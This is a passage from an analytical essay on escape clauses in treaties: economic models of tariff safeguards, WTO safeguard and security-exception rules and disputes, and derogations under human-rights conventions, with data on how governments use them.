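Here γ* is the pressure at which a government is just willing to use the clause, and γ₀ is what that pressure would be if there were no wait. 1 − H(γ*) is the chance that next year's pressure exceeds γ*, and E* is the average pressure when it does. In the model, patient governments can sustain such a system (Proposition 6), and it is better than the best single binding if all levels of pressure are about equally likely (Proposition 7). This is because the best single binding is a compromise that is too low for the governments under the most pressure. A waiting rule lets those governments go higher and discourages some of the others from following.

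The proof covers only an escape binding slightly above the normal one, and the gain can be very small. With γ spread evenly between 1 and 1.7 and a discount factor of 0.9, γ₀ is 1.6 and γ* is about 1.606. The wait then deters only about 6% of the governments that would like to exceed the binding. A government wants to exceed it only one year in seven, so it loses little by giving up next year's right to do so. A waiting rule strongly deters a government only when it expects to need the clause again soon.

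A waiting rule is also unhelpful when pressure persists. If the gain from invoking the clause were the same every year, each government would invoke it every second year, whether the gain was large or small, and the rule would no longer distinguish real need from pretence. A government may face an even worse year while it waits to use the clause again, and it must then resist the pressure or break the treaty, which is the choice that escape clauses are supposed to prevent.

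Still, a waiting rule is much easier to run than a payment. Governments don't have to agree on the value of the harm, and outsiders only have to remember who used the clause and when. Waiting also avoids angering a second lobby, which compensation through another tariff can do.

### Proving the case

None of these devices measures the pressure a government faces. Bagwell and Staiger note that the WTO, with its stronger courts, may instead be trying to uncover the facts by investigation, but they leave open whether this works.

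Economists trace the idea of investigating only some claims to Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*. In his model, people want to insure one another against bad luck, but nobody else knows how much a person has unless someone pays to find out. Under the best contract, only some people are checked. Ordinary debt works this way. A borrower who repays the fixed sum gives the lender no reason to look at his books, but one who says he can't repay must open them.

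Beshkar and Bond apply this to tariffs in a system they call cap and escape. A government may set any tariff below the cap (the tariff binding) without justifying it. To go above the cap, it must bear the cost of an investigation that reveals the true pressure it faces, and it may then charge the tariff that is best for the two countries together. Governments below the cap choose different tariffs according to their pressure, whereas in Townsend's contract all borrowers who avoid investigation repay the same sum.

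A government under little pressure has no reason to ask for an investigation, because the findings would entitle it only to a low tariff. The treaty must still specify how much pressure justifies an investigation. Suppose an investigation costs 3, and moving from the cap to the jointly best tariff would gain the importing country 7 and cost its partner 5. The importing country would pay 3 to gain 7, but the two countries together would gain only 2, which is less than the investigation costs, so the treaty should not allow it. Beshkar and Bond therefore set the threshold higher than the importing country would like (Lemma 2), and they compare it to the WTO's requirement that an industry show "serious" injury. This result doesn't change if other countries bear part of the cost.

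If investigations become cheaper, the best cap falls or stays the same (Proposition 2). A high cap is useful mainly to governments under strong pressure. Once those governments can use an investigation to prove that they face such pressure, the cap only has to suit the others.

Whether requiring proof of pressure is better than a looser cap depends largely on the gap between the tariff a government wants and the one that is best for both countries together. Larger countries have a wider gap because they have more power over world prices. In one example, a government gives its industry's profits up to 50 per cent more weight than other interests, with every value equally likely, and foreign suppliers are twice as productive for their size. The jointly best tariff then ranges from 0 to 33 per cent, depending on the pressure. Without investigations, the best cap is 29 per cent for a country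 with a quarter of the world market and 20 per cent for one with half. For a country with 60 per cent or more, the best cap is about 14 per cent, and the country charges that tariff every year, so it has no flexibility. In a year of extreme pressure, a 33 per cent tariff would hurt its partner but give the two governments the highest combined payoff, and the country could charge it only after an investigation.

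For countries with less than half the market, Beshkar and Bond prove that the best tariff cap and the pressure needed to justify an investigation both fall as the country grows (Proposition 3). The rule fails for very large countries, because they trade so little relative to their size that the gain from a better tariff may not cover a fixed cost. If the gap between the two tariffs narrows as pressure rises, and all levels of pressure are equally likely, the best treaty gives a country either room under the cap or the right to prove its case, but not both (Proposition 4).

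The design also applies outside trade. In *Commitment versus flexibility with costly verification*, Halac and Yared (2020) study any principal who must give some freedom to a better-informed agent with a bias towards higher actions. They find that a threshold with an escape clause is the best rule when checking takes few enough resources. When it takes more, the principal may do better to check only intermediate actions. Presumably the highest actions then need no check because, like the exact tariff of 95, they are too extreme to tempt an agent who doesn't need them.

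Beshkar and Bond rule out payments between governments once the treaty is in force. If governments could pay each other without waste, Bagwell and Staiger's schedule would produce the best tariffs with no investigation. Beshkar and Bond also assume that an investigation reveals political pressure exactly. Real trade investigations look at imports and the injury to an industry, but Beshkar and Bond justify using pressure instead by arguing that declining industries usually press their governments hardest.

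### When the clause creates the pressure

All these models treat the pressure on a government as an outside shock. Buzard (2020), in the draft paper *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, objects that much of it comes from lobbies, which respond to the treaty's rules. In her model, γ depends both on outside shocks, such as a fall in foreign prices, and on how hard the industry's lobby works after the governments sign the treaty.

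Suppose a government can use the escape clause whenever the political pressure on it, γ, reaches 1.6. In a bad year, a shock alone raises γ to 1.6. In a quiet year γ would be 1.2, but the lobby makes a little more effort and adds the missing 0.4 to unlock the higher tariff. If the lobby wants a tariff above the escape binding and can always raise the pressure this way, the government never applies the normal tariff (Proposition 3).

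The devices described above don't solve this problem, because the government really is under heavy pressure. An investigation of the kind Beshkar and Bond describe would confirm its claim, unless the investigators could separate the pressure caused by the shock from the pressure added by the lobby, which Buzard considers prohibitively difficult. Payments don't deter the lobby, because it gets the tariff while the rest of the country pays. Specifying an exact tariff doesn't help either, because the lobby then knows how much to ask for.

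How damaging this is depends on the lobby and the government. If lobbying became expensive quickly, the lobby might not find it worthwhile to make up the difference by lobbying more in quiet years, and the clause would work as intended. Buzard also concedes that the extra lobbying is a problem only if it leaves governments worse off, and politicians may welcome some of it, since it often comes as campaign money. Lobbies also can't be the only source of pressure. If they were, governments in her model would always charge the highest tariff the treaty allows, since no lobby would work for a tariff it didn't get, but real governments sometimes charge less.

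In Buzard's model, a treaty can deal with this by tying the escape clause to the economic shock and ignoring the political pressure. It allows relief when economic facts that outsiders can check, such as a surge in imports, show that an industry has suffered, and it limits the tariff to the level needed to repair the injury. A lobby then gains nothing under the clause by pushing harder. It can still push its government into a higher tariff, but that openly breaches the treaty, and the partner retaliates. Buzard thinks this explains why the WTO's conditions for a safeguard refer to economic indicators and not politics.

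Buzard also argues that a waiting rule, unlike compensation, falls directly on the lobby, since the industry itself loses the chance of protection later. Bagwell and Staiger's model has no lobbies, so it can't provide this reason to prefer waiting. Buzard doesn't model this effect formally, however, and her treatment of patience suggests some caution. Patient governments are better at keeping treaties, but a patient lobby will work harder to break one because it gives more weight to the many years of high tariffs that would follow (her Proposition 2 allows for this).

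Lobbies also act before a treaty takes effect. Buzard argues in *Trade Agreements in the Shadow of Lobbying* that the higher the tariffs an agreement sets, the less effort lobbies make to block its ratification. An escape clause might reduce opposition in the same way, making ratification easier but leading to more lobbying later.

Tying an escape clause to economic injury takes away some of its power to relieve political pressure, which was its original purpose. The permitted tariff matches the damage to the industry, and may be much lower than the government needs to satisfy its voters or parliament. Buzard suggests that this mismatch may partly explain why governments seldom use safeguards, and that lobbies may have turned to forms of protection that are easier to manipulate, such as duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices. The Swiss government's difficulty in 2014 came from a referendum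 on immigration. A clause that required proof of economic harm would have helped it only if immigration had measurably hurt the economy, whatever the voters believed.

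## The trade safeguard: what it requires, what it costs and how long it lasts

Under the WTO's safeguard rules, a government that wants to shelter an industry has to show that rising imports have seriously injured that industry, whatever voters or lobbies want. The rules come from GATT's Article XIX and the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which was negotiated in the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that also created the WTO in 1995.

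The European Union's steel safeguard is a recent example that ran its full course. The EU opened its investigation in 2018 (WTO, *Safeguard Initiations by Reporting Member*) and applied the safeguard in 2019 (WTO, *Safeguard Measures by Reporting Member*). It expired in 2026.

### What a government must prove

The importing country's own authorities carry out the investigation, often after a petition from the industry. They must give public notice, let importers and exporters present evidence and argue whether protection would serve the public interest, and publish a report of their findings.

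First, imports must have risen, either absolutely or relative to domestic production. Suppose imports stay at 100,000 tonnes a year while domestic output falls from 400,000 tonnes to 200,000. This meets the condition because imports have risen from a quarter of domestic production to half.

The industry must also have suffered serious injury, which the agreement defines as "a significant overall impairment" in its position. A threat of injury is enough only if the injury is clearly imminent and the finding rests on facts, not conjecture. The authorities must consider measurable factors, including market share, sales, output, productivity, capacity use, profits and employment.

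The imports must also have caused the injury. If an industry has lost 1,000 jobs and automation explains 600 of them, the authorities may not blame imports for those 600. Article XIX adds that the imports must result from unforeseen developments, which was the issue in the dispute over fur felt hats. The newer agreement doesn't repeat this condition, but it still applies. According to the WTO's guide to its case law, the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, held in a case about Korean dairy safeguards that both texts apply in full.

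A government that can't wait for the end of the investigation may impose a provisional safeguard for up to 200 days, preferably as a tariff. It has to refund any tariff it collected if the investigation finds no injury.

### Compensation and retaliation

A government must notify the WTO's Committee on Safeguards immediately when it opens an investigation, when it finds injury and when it decides to act. The Philippines, for example, opened an investigation into pork imports on 9 October 2026 and notified the committee on 21 October (WTO, *The Philippines launches safeguard investigation on pork*, 2026). Before acting, the government must also offer to consult the main exporting countries about its evidence and about compensation.

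If the countries reach no agreement within 30 days, the exporting countries may retaliate by suspending concessions of equivalent value. They must do so within 90 days of the start of the safeguard and give 30 days' notice, and the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods can object. However, the agreement bars retaliation for the first three years if imports have risen absolutely and the safeguard complies with the rules. In the example above, imports stayed at 100,000 tonnes, so exporters could retaliate without waiting three years.

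Exporting countries can contest a safeguard, as they did with the United Kingdom's on steel. The UK kept the EU's steel restrictions after leaving the EU, and other WTO members complained that it had not investigated whether its own industry was suffering. India proposed an extra duty of 15 per cent on 22 British products, including whisky, cheese and diesel engine parts, according to India Seatrade News.

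### The time limit

A safeguard may last up to four years. The government can extend it to eight if its authorities find that the industry still needs protection and is adjusting to competition. Developing countries may add another two years. If a safeguard is expected to last more than a year, the government must loosen it at regular intervals, and an extension may not be stricter than the measure was at the end of the first period. A tariff that starts at 25 per cent might fall to 20, then 15, then 10, and an extension would have to begin at 10 or less.

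After that, the waiting rule bars another safeguard on the same product for as long as the last one lasted, and for at least two years. An industry that has had eight years of protection must go without a safeguard for the next eight. As an exception, a government can repeat a safeguard of 180 days or less after a year if it hasn't used more than two on that product in the past five years.

A safeguard can last at most eight years, including any provisional period, and the EU's steel safeguard came close to that limit. After it expired, the EU modified its tariff commitments on some steel products in July 2026. Japan objected at the committee's meeting on 26 October that the change seemed intended to keep restrictions equivalent to the old ones, according to the WTO's account (2026). The EU replied that the new measure was not a safeguard.

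The UK followed the same route. It proposed raising its maximum permitted duties on 388 categories of steel products to as much as 50 per cent and defended this as a legitimate use of its right to modify its concessions, according to Financial Express' *Steel import curbs by UK, Canada under WTO scrutiny*. Several countries asked how it would compensate them.

Tariff commitments renegotiated under GATT's Article XXVIII have no time limit, so in steel, as in the hat case, a permanent change of terms followed a temporary suspension. The waiting rule may have encouraged this, since the EU would otherwise have had to leave its steelmakers without a safeguard for about as long as it had protected them. The steel industry's troubles have outlasted the eight-year limit on safeguards, so the limit could end the safeguard but not the pressure for protection. Renegotiation at least obliges the government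 to bargain with the countries that lose from it.

### Cheaper ways to protect an industry

GATT members invoked Article XIX only about 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping duties more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards, according to Rosendorff and Milner. Antidumping duties are extra duties on imports that foreign firms sell too cheaply, typically for less than they charge at home. American firms showed the same preference. Their filings under the US escape clause never averaged more than eleven a year, whereas their cases against dumped or subsidised imports reached an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s.

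The number of antidumping cases somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a safeguard applies to imports from everywhere, while an antidumping duty applies to a particular exporting country. An industry that wants protection from five countries therefore needs five duties. But the gap is far too wide for this to explain all of it.

Rosendorff and Milner attribute the gap to cost. A government that used the safeguard had to compensate exporters or accept retaliation, but it owed nothing for an antidumping duty, because it was accusing the exporters of unfair trade. Rosendorff and Milner also note that Article XIX set the highest standard of proof of any GATT safeguard mechanism. Because the safeguard was both the most expensive option and the hardest to justify, we can't tell from the number of cases how much of the gap was due to cost.

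Governments also pressed exporting countries to accept voluntary export restraints. Suppose a country imports 1,000 cars a year at $20,000 each, and the exporters agree to send only 800. If the price rises to $22,000, they collect an extra $2,000 on each car, or $1.6 million, and lose only the profit on the 200 cars they no longer sell. Under a $2,000 tariff that cut imports by the same amount, the importing government would collect the $1.6 million instead. This extra revenue is why exporters often preferred a restraint to the antidumping duty they would otherwise have faced.

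Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, adds that a restraint could do less economic damage than a safeguard followed by retaliation, because retaliation causes further losses. But a restraint applied only to chosen countries, whereas GATT required safeguards to treat all suppliers alike.

Economists usually prefer safeguards to the alternatives because treating all exporters equally avoids moving purchases from the cheapest foreign producer to a less efficient one. A government that uses a safeguard also doesn't accuse the exporters of anything, and only admits that its own industry is struggling. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, calls this "honest protectionism".

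### What happened when the price fell

Officials at GATT thought that the consequences of using the safeguard were driving governments to methods the officials liked less. The Uruguay Round agreement therefore suspended retaliation for three years and banned voluntary export restraints, giving members four years to phase out existing ones. Each importing member could keep one restraint until the end of 1999 if its partner agreed, but the only exception listed was the limit on Japanese car exports to the EU.

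Rosendorff and Milner see the lighter penalty for using safeguards as evidence that governments design escape clauses rationally. If a lighter penalty encourages use, governments should then have used safeguards more often. Bown found little sign of this in the early years, when governments took 20 safeguard measures between 1995 and 2000 but imposed 333 antidumping measures between 1995 and 1997. The longer record fits Rosendorff and Milner's view better.

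| Period | Safeguards applied | Antidumping measures | Antidumping measures per safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | 18 | More than 700 | About 39 |
| 1995–2023 | 213 | 4,521 | About 21 |

Between the two periods, safeguards rose from about two a year to about seven, and the ratio of antidumping measures to safeguards fell by almost half. The earlier figures come from Bown and the later ones from the WTO, whose antidumping count stops in June 2023.

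However, the main users of safeguards changed. Australia, the European Community, the United States and Canada accounted for 111 of the 150 safeguards under GATT, but for only 13 of the 213 that followed. Indonesia, India and Türkiye applied 72 of those 213. If the burden of using a safeguard had been the main obstacle, the four earlier users should have returned when it fell. The new users may have had other reasons, such as having recently opened their markets.

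Bown's explanation is that antidumping still served governments better than the safeguard. If a government imposes a doubtful antidumping duty and loses the resulting dispute, its partner can retaliate only in proportion to the harm. Often the two sides settle for less. In a dispute with Switzerland over paper, for example, Australia simply ended its provisional duties and refunded the money. A government that abuses antidumping therefore risks losing no more than one that uses a safeguard and compensates its partners in full, and it loses nothing if nobody complains.

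Antidumping rules also still allow something very like a voluntary export restraint. A foreign firm can end a case by promising to raise its prices, which reduces its sales but lets it keep the higher price on what it still sells. Bown concludes that changing the safeguard rules is not enough unless the rules on antidumping and disputes change too. In other words, the use of an escape clause depends on how burdensome it is compared with the other ways out. Rosendorff and Milner's model leaves out those alternatives.

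### Proof in place of payment

In *Seeking Escape*, Pelc (2009) questions whether compensation was ever what kept the safeguard from being abused. He argues that compensation faded after the 1950s, long before the Uruguay Round restricted the right to retaliate, and that GATT members came to rely instead on checking whether the hardship was severe and had come from outside the country. If he is right, the practice was about to decline when the United States compensated France and Italy over hats.

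The penalty for using a safeguard apparently shrank for decades, yet governments invoked Article XIX only three or four times a year on average. This conflicts with Rosendorff and Milner's claim that governments would invoke an escape clause constantly if there were no penalty for using it. Pelc's account explains why governments invoked it so rarely if those with weak claims expected others to reject those claims.

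But the same figures are consistent with the opposite view. Governments under pressure could use antidumping duties and export restraints instead, so safeguards could stay rare even if nothing discouraged their misuse. Safeguards were also always burdensome to use, because the investigation takes time and money, and a safeguard applies to all suppliers and so offends many countries at once. Rosendorff and Milner count the expense of making a case as part of this burden, so the two accounts partly overlap.

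The text of the WTO agreement fits Pelc's account better. The serious injury requirement concerns how severe the harm is, while the rules on causation and unforeseen developments concern whether it came from outside. The three-year bar on retaliation also depends on proof. It protects a government that can show an absolute rise in imports, but one that can show only a relative rise may face retaliation from the start.

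Some evidence suggests that the investigations screen out weak claims. Between 1995 and 2023, governments opened 424 safeguard investigations and applied 213 safeguards, about one for every two investigations. By comparison, the WTO's *Anti-dumping Initiations by Exporter* lists 6,658 antidumping investigations up to June 2023, and about two in three led to a measure. But some of the unsuccessful safeguard cases may have ended for other reasons, such as the government finding another way to help the industry.

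The investigators also work for the government that wants the protection. Mosley and Rosendorff (2024), in *A Domestic Political Economy of Package Treaties*, are much less favorable to temporary relief than the 2001 model. They conclude that such relief, in which they include antidumping duties as well as safeguards, angered trading partners and delayed the movement of workers and capital out of declining industries. Governments accused one another of disguised protectionism, and WTO tribunals often agreed. National investigations evidently let through many claims that outside judges later rejected.

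The choice between proof and payment also depends on the treaty's subject, because proof works only when outsiders can get the facts. In trade they mostly can, since customs offices record imports and firms report their output and employment.

### The surge of 2025 and 2026

WTO members opened four safeguard investigations in 2022, 12 in 2023, 16 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 21 in the first half of 2026, according to *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations*. At that pace, the 2026 total would pass the record of 34 set in 2002. Some of the new cases came from countries that rarely use the clause. New Zealand, which opened an investigation into aluminium extrusions, had opened none between 1995 and 2023.

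The committee's workload has grown as well. It reviewed safeguard actions on 22 products in spring 2025 (VietNamNet, *Vietnam attends WTO meetings on trade defence*), 30 that October (Bahamas Trade Info, *WTO members review safeguard actions, discuss proposals to suspend concessions*, 2025), 38 in April 2026 (Freight News, *WTO members review safeguard actions, exchange views on measures affecting steel products*, 2026) and 39 in October 2026. Steel and other metals made up between a quarter and a third of the products each time.

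The blog post found no pattern in the products, which range from office paper and tyres to breakfast cereals, but suggested that Chinese exports might be part of the cause. Steel shows a more specific reason why safeguards may be becoming more attractive despite their stricter conditions. Governments opened 75 antidumping and anti-subsidy investigations into steel in 2025, according to the OECD's *Steel market pressures mount as global capacity reaches new high* (2026), more than five times the number of safeguard investigations into all products together. But exporters are increasingly avoiding these duties, in part by shipping Chinese steel through Southeast Asian countries. A safeguard is harder to avoid this way because it covers imports from every source, except small suppliers among developing countries.

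Protection in one country also creates pressure for it in others. In November 2026, Canada told the Council for Trade in Goods that it had restricted steel imports partly because of trade diversion and the effects of American security tariffs. Steel that can't enter one market goes to another, where the rise in imports may help justify a safeguard. Rosendorff and Milner's model doesn't include this effect because it treats the pressures in different countries as independent. In a market with as much spare capacity as steel, tolerating one partner's escape may lead to several more.

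Bilateral agreements have begun to deal with safeguards separately. Switzerland wanted its own safeguard clause in its package with the EU, while India wanted to limit the UK's safeguard and won concessions on British steel restrictions as part of their trade agreement, according to Financial Express. Such concessions make a safeguard easier for one partner to accept, but suppliers without a deal can face stricter treatment, and buyers may again switch from the cheapest producer to a favoured one.

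## Who decides whether an emergency is real

In 2018 the Trump administration imposed the security tariffs that Canada blamed for diverting steel, an extra 25 per cent on imported steel and 10 per cent on imported aluminium. A safeguard would have required an injury investigation and exposed the United States to claims for compensation. The administration instead relied on GATT's security exception, Article XXI, and maintained that only the United States could judge whether it applied.

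Human-rights treaties take nearly the opposite approach. A government that suspends rights in an emergency must announce the suspension and give reasons, and a court or committee can review its conduct.

### What "which it considers" covers

Article XXI(b) lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The last condition makes the exception resemble an escape clause, but the article sets no deadline and requires no compensation.

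The narrowest reading of "which it considers" lets a government decide for itself only whether its action is necessary. A wider reading also lets it decide what its essential security interests are. The widest reading also lets it decide whether there is an emergency, which makes the whole provision self-judging.

No panel had interpreted Article XXI before 2019, according to teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025). In the first case, Ukraine challenged Russia's decision to restrict and then largely ban the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that its use of Article XXI put the measures beyond review. The United States, a third party in the case, argued that the dispute was "non-justiciable" because no legal standard existed for judging how a government sees its own security.

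In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the three listed situations limit a government's discretion, which they could not do if the government also decided whether they existed. It defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes don't qualify unless they raise concerns about defence or public order.

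The panel found support in the records of 1947, when the American delegation in Geneva argued over the same point. The War Department's representative wanted each country to interpret the exception for itself. Another delegate thought it would be better to give up the planned trade charter than to let countries escape it on the pretext of national security. The delegation voted for outside review, but seventy years later the United States was arguing that each country should interpret the exception for itself.

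After deciding that it could review Russia's claim of an emergency, the panel ruled in Russia's favour. Russia would not describe the emergency. It offered a "hypothetical" involving unrest in a neighbouring country, refugees and sanctions, and then pointed to a report in which Ukraine had mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel relied on United Nations resolutions and other countries' sanctions on Russia to find that an emergency existed. It left Russia wide discretion over its security interests and required only that the measures be a plausible way to protect them.

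The panel also considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency. A state can therefore help cause a crisis and then rely on it, much as the lobbies in Buzard's model create the pressure that allows a government to use a safeguard. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* describes the article as a rule about when a government may act, without restricting what the government does once an emergency exists.

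### The ruling on steel

China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each challenged the American metal tariffs. The United States argued that "which it considers" applied to the whole provision. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), a trade-law blog post, the United States suggested that the drafters might have put the reference to war earlier in the clause, so that a party could take, in time of war or other emergency, any action which it considers necessary. This rewording arguably hurts the American case, because it makes the emergency look even more like a separate condition that somebody else could check.

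The United States also claimed that the world's steel surplus was itself an emergency in international relations, as Johnson recounts in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*. The panels rejected this in December 2022. According to Kobayashi's *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, a case note for Japan's trade ministry, they did not rely on the 2019 report, but they too concluded that they could review the claim, and they required an emergency at least comparable to war in gravity. The tariffs therefore broke American promises on maximum duties and equal treatment of trading partners, as the WTO (2022) set out in the case China brought.

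The United States rejected the findings and said it would not remove the duties, according to *WTO says Trump's metals tariffs broke rules as U.S. rejects findings* (2022). It also appealed, which left the ruling without legal effect indefinitely because the Appellate Body could not hear the case while the United States was blocking the appointment of its members. In September 2026 the United States blocked the appointments for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The WTO's General Council met the following month but made no decision on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

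China had meanwhile imposed its own duties on American goods, arguing that the steel tariffs were really safeguards, which would have entitled it to retaliate. The panel in that case ruled for the United States, its first win after the four losses, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. By invoking the security exception, the United States had avoided the retaliation that a safeguard would have allowed, even though four panels had found that the exception didn't apply. Bown's point about antidumping holds here too, since governments choose among all the available ways out of their commitments.

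### A committee that asks questions

GATT treats a shortage of foreign reserves differently. Article XII lets a government in balance-of-payments trouble (roughly, one struggling to pay for what it buys abroad) restrict imports for a time. The government must then explain the restrictions to a committee of WTO members, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives the committee its own assessment of the country's finances.

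The United States used this route in February 2026 to impose a 10 per cent surcharge on most imports. Other members questioned how serious the US difficulties were, whether the surcharge was necessary and why some countries and products were exempt, according to EIN Presswire's *WTO members review temporary US import surcharges* (2026). The committee closed its consultations in October because the surcharge had ended on 24 July (WTO, 2026).

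This arrangement falls between a self-judging clause and a court. The government has to defend its claim to others who have independent figures, but it risks no more than embarrassment. The committee's contribution in this case is unclear, because American law already required the surcharge to end on 24 July unless Congress extended it.

### Derogation and its conditions

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a United Nations treaty, and the European Convention on Human Rights allow derogation on similar terms. Unusually, the drafters included an escape clause to restrain states. In 1947 the United Kingdom argued that a treaty without one might not strictly bind states in wartime, which would leave them free to suspend rights as they pleased. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) recounts this history and sets out the conditions in Article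 4 of the ICCPR.

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government suspend some rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend certain protections, including the prohibitions of murder, torture and slavery. It must also tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why, and later the date on which it restores them. Article 15 of the European Convention has the same basic structure.

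A safeguard can last at most eight years, but neither treaty sets a maximum period for a derogation. A derogation may last as long as the emergency makes it necessary, which leaves its length to the reviewers: the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind states, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which issues non-binding views.

International tribunals usually accept a government's word that an emergency exists, but they often find fault with its response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Its highest court and later the European Court accepted that there was an emergency but held the derogation invalid because it applied only to foreigners. After the failed coup of 2016 in Türkiye, the European Court again accepted the emergency but held in 2018 that the detention of the journalist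 Mehmet Hasan Altan went further than the situation required.

This division of labour suits courts because judges rarely have the intelligence reports they would need to dispute a threat, but they can ask why a measure against terrorism exempts citizens, who may also be terrorists. The WTO panels instead examined whether there was an emergency and hardly examined the measures.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether there is an emergency | What others can review |
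|---|---|---|
| Article XXI, as the United States reads it | The government using it | Nothing |
| Article XXI, as the panels read it | The panel | Whether the emergency exists, and little about the measures |
| Balance-of-payments restriction | The government, after which members question it | Its finances and its measures, without a binding verdict |
| Derogation | The government, and tribunals usually agree | Whether the measures are strictly necessary and leave protected rights intact |

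### Which governments derogate

Hafner-Burton and colleagues found 586 derogations filed by 33 states under the ICCPR and the European and American human-rights conventions. Peru alone filed 264, partly because its constitution limits a state of emergency to sixty days and each renewal produced another notice. The researchers therefore recorded whether each state had a derogation in force in a given year, rather than counting notices.

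They also needed to know when states could have derogated. Their coders read the US State Department's annual human-rights reports from 1976 onwards and looked for wars, unrest, terrorism, natural disasters and other emergencies, whether or not the government had declared one. They found 1,193 country-years between 1977 and 2007 in which a party to one of the treaties faced an emergency. States derogated in about a fifth of them.

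Stable democracies derogated more often than other states, and so did countries whose courts could review the government's actions. The researchers attribute this to domestic political uncertainty. A government that restricts liberties doesn't know how long voters and judges will tolerate it. By derogating, it signals to them that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. This gives the government more time, but it also gives critics a standard to hold it to. If the notice limits the derogation to one region, one right and twelve months, everyone can see when the government goes further.

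The researchers tested four other explanations, including the possibility that governments derogate to reassure foreign donors and trading partners, and found no support for them. The table converts their combined estimates into odds, relative to a stable democracy whose courts can review the government, to show which institution matters more.

| Type of state | Relative odds of derogating in an emergency year |
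|---|---|
| Stable democracy, courts can review | 1 |
| Not a stable democracy, courts can review | 0.45 |
| Not a stable democracy, courts cannot review | 0.27 |
| Stable democracy, courts cannot review | 0.14 |

The difference between the last two rows is too small for the data to confirm, but stable democracies without such courts clearly don't derogate more than other states. The evidence that governments derogate with judges in mind is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so with voters in mind. But the measure of courts is crude because it records only whether a court has the power of review, not whether it is willing to use it.

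The notices also fit the explanation. Among states that derogated, those with reviewing courts were about 30 percentage points more likely to state the expected duration. Long derogations fit less well. Israel has had one in force since 1991, and Colombia, Türkiye, Venezuela and the United Kingdom have also derogated for years on end while they were stable democracies with reviewing courts. Most of these cases involved severe violence, which voters and judges might accept as a reason, but the researchers concede that this doesn't explain all of them.

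### Acting without invoking the clause

In four-fifths of the emergency years, governments did not derogate. Some had no need to, since a flood, for example, may not require suspending any rights. Others, according to Hafner-Burton and colleagues, violated the treaty without giving notice, because neither voters nor courts could hold them to account and a notice would only have drawn attention.

Critics of strict review also fear that a government with a good case will keep quiet if it doesn't trust the reviewer. Strict review has this effect only if the government can get away with suspending the right without invoking the clause. Suppose a tribunal wrongly rejects three in ten honest claims, and a government loses 10 points when its claim is rejected. If it invokes the clause, it loses 3 points on average. If it suspends the right quietly and has a two-in-ten chance of losing the same 10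 points, it loses only 2 on average, so it keeps quiet. If its own courts would catch it nine times in ten, it would lose 9 on average by keeping quiet, so it invokes the clause. These numbers are invented, but the result matches the finding that governments with reviewing courts derogate more.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, only ten of the 47 states then bound by the European Convention derogated from it, among them Estonia, Latvia and Romania. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom did not, although they confined most of their populations to their homes. They could argue that they did not need to, because the convention already allows limits on movement and assembly to protect public health. Where ordinary limits stretch that far, governments can impose such restrictions without the notice and explicit end date that come with a derogation.

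*Pandemic Pass?* finds that, contrary to what the 2011 study suggests, the states that derogated during the pandemic were not mainly strong democracies. Some researchers think governments were responding to the World Health Organization's warnings. Another possibility is that governments with strong courts had a good chance of winning court cases without a derogation in a pandemic, unlike in a terrorist campaign.

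*Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (Neumayer 2013) proposes a test of whether derogations restrain abuse. If violations of the rights that governments may never suspend also rise during a notified emergency, the treaty's limits are not working. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite Neumayer's finding that autocracies violated most of the rights in the ICCPR more often during emergencies. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* examines whether governments that were already weakening democracy exploited the pandemic, a question earlier research had left open.

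Ukraine widened its derogation after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. Nobody doubts that the emergency is real, so reviewers instead have to judge which restrictions remain necessary after years of war.

### The case for broad exceptions

For decades governments rarely abused the self-judging reading of Article XXI, even though little stopped them. Until 1989 a government could block GATT from setting up a panel to hear a complaint against it. The 2019 panel found that most uses of the emergency provision had involved armed conflict or acute international crises, not disguised protection. Governments may have held back because each would have suffered if the others had used the exception freely. That lasted until a large country decided it could do without this mutual restraint.

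Secrecy is another argument for leaving the decision to the government using the clause. Article XXI(a) allows a government to withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security, and a claim about a rival's weapons or AI programme may depend on intelligence that the government can't show to a panel. The withdrawal clauses of arms-control treaties similarly let each party decide for itself whether its "supreme interests" are in danger.

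Some defenders go further and doubt that security can be separated from commerce. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 remark that "trade policy is national security policy". A country that can't make steel may struggle to make tanks, so a steel tariff can serve both purposes. Some trade lawyers see mixed motives as an advantage, because they can bring industry support to other causes. American shrimpers, for example, supported a ban on shrimp caught in ways that kill sea turtles. On this view, a court should ask only whether the permitted purpose was the main one. That test would be hard to apply to the steel tariffs, because a government that wants to protect its industry will say that security is its main purpose.

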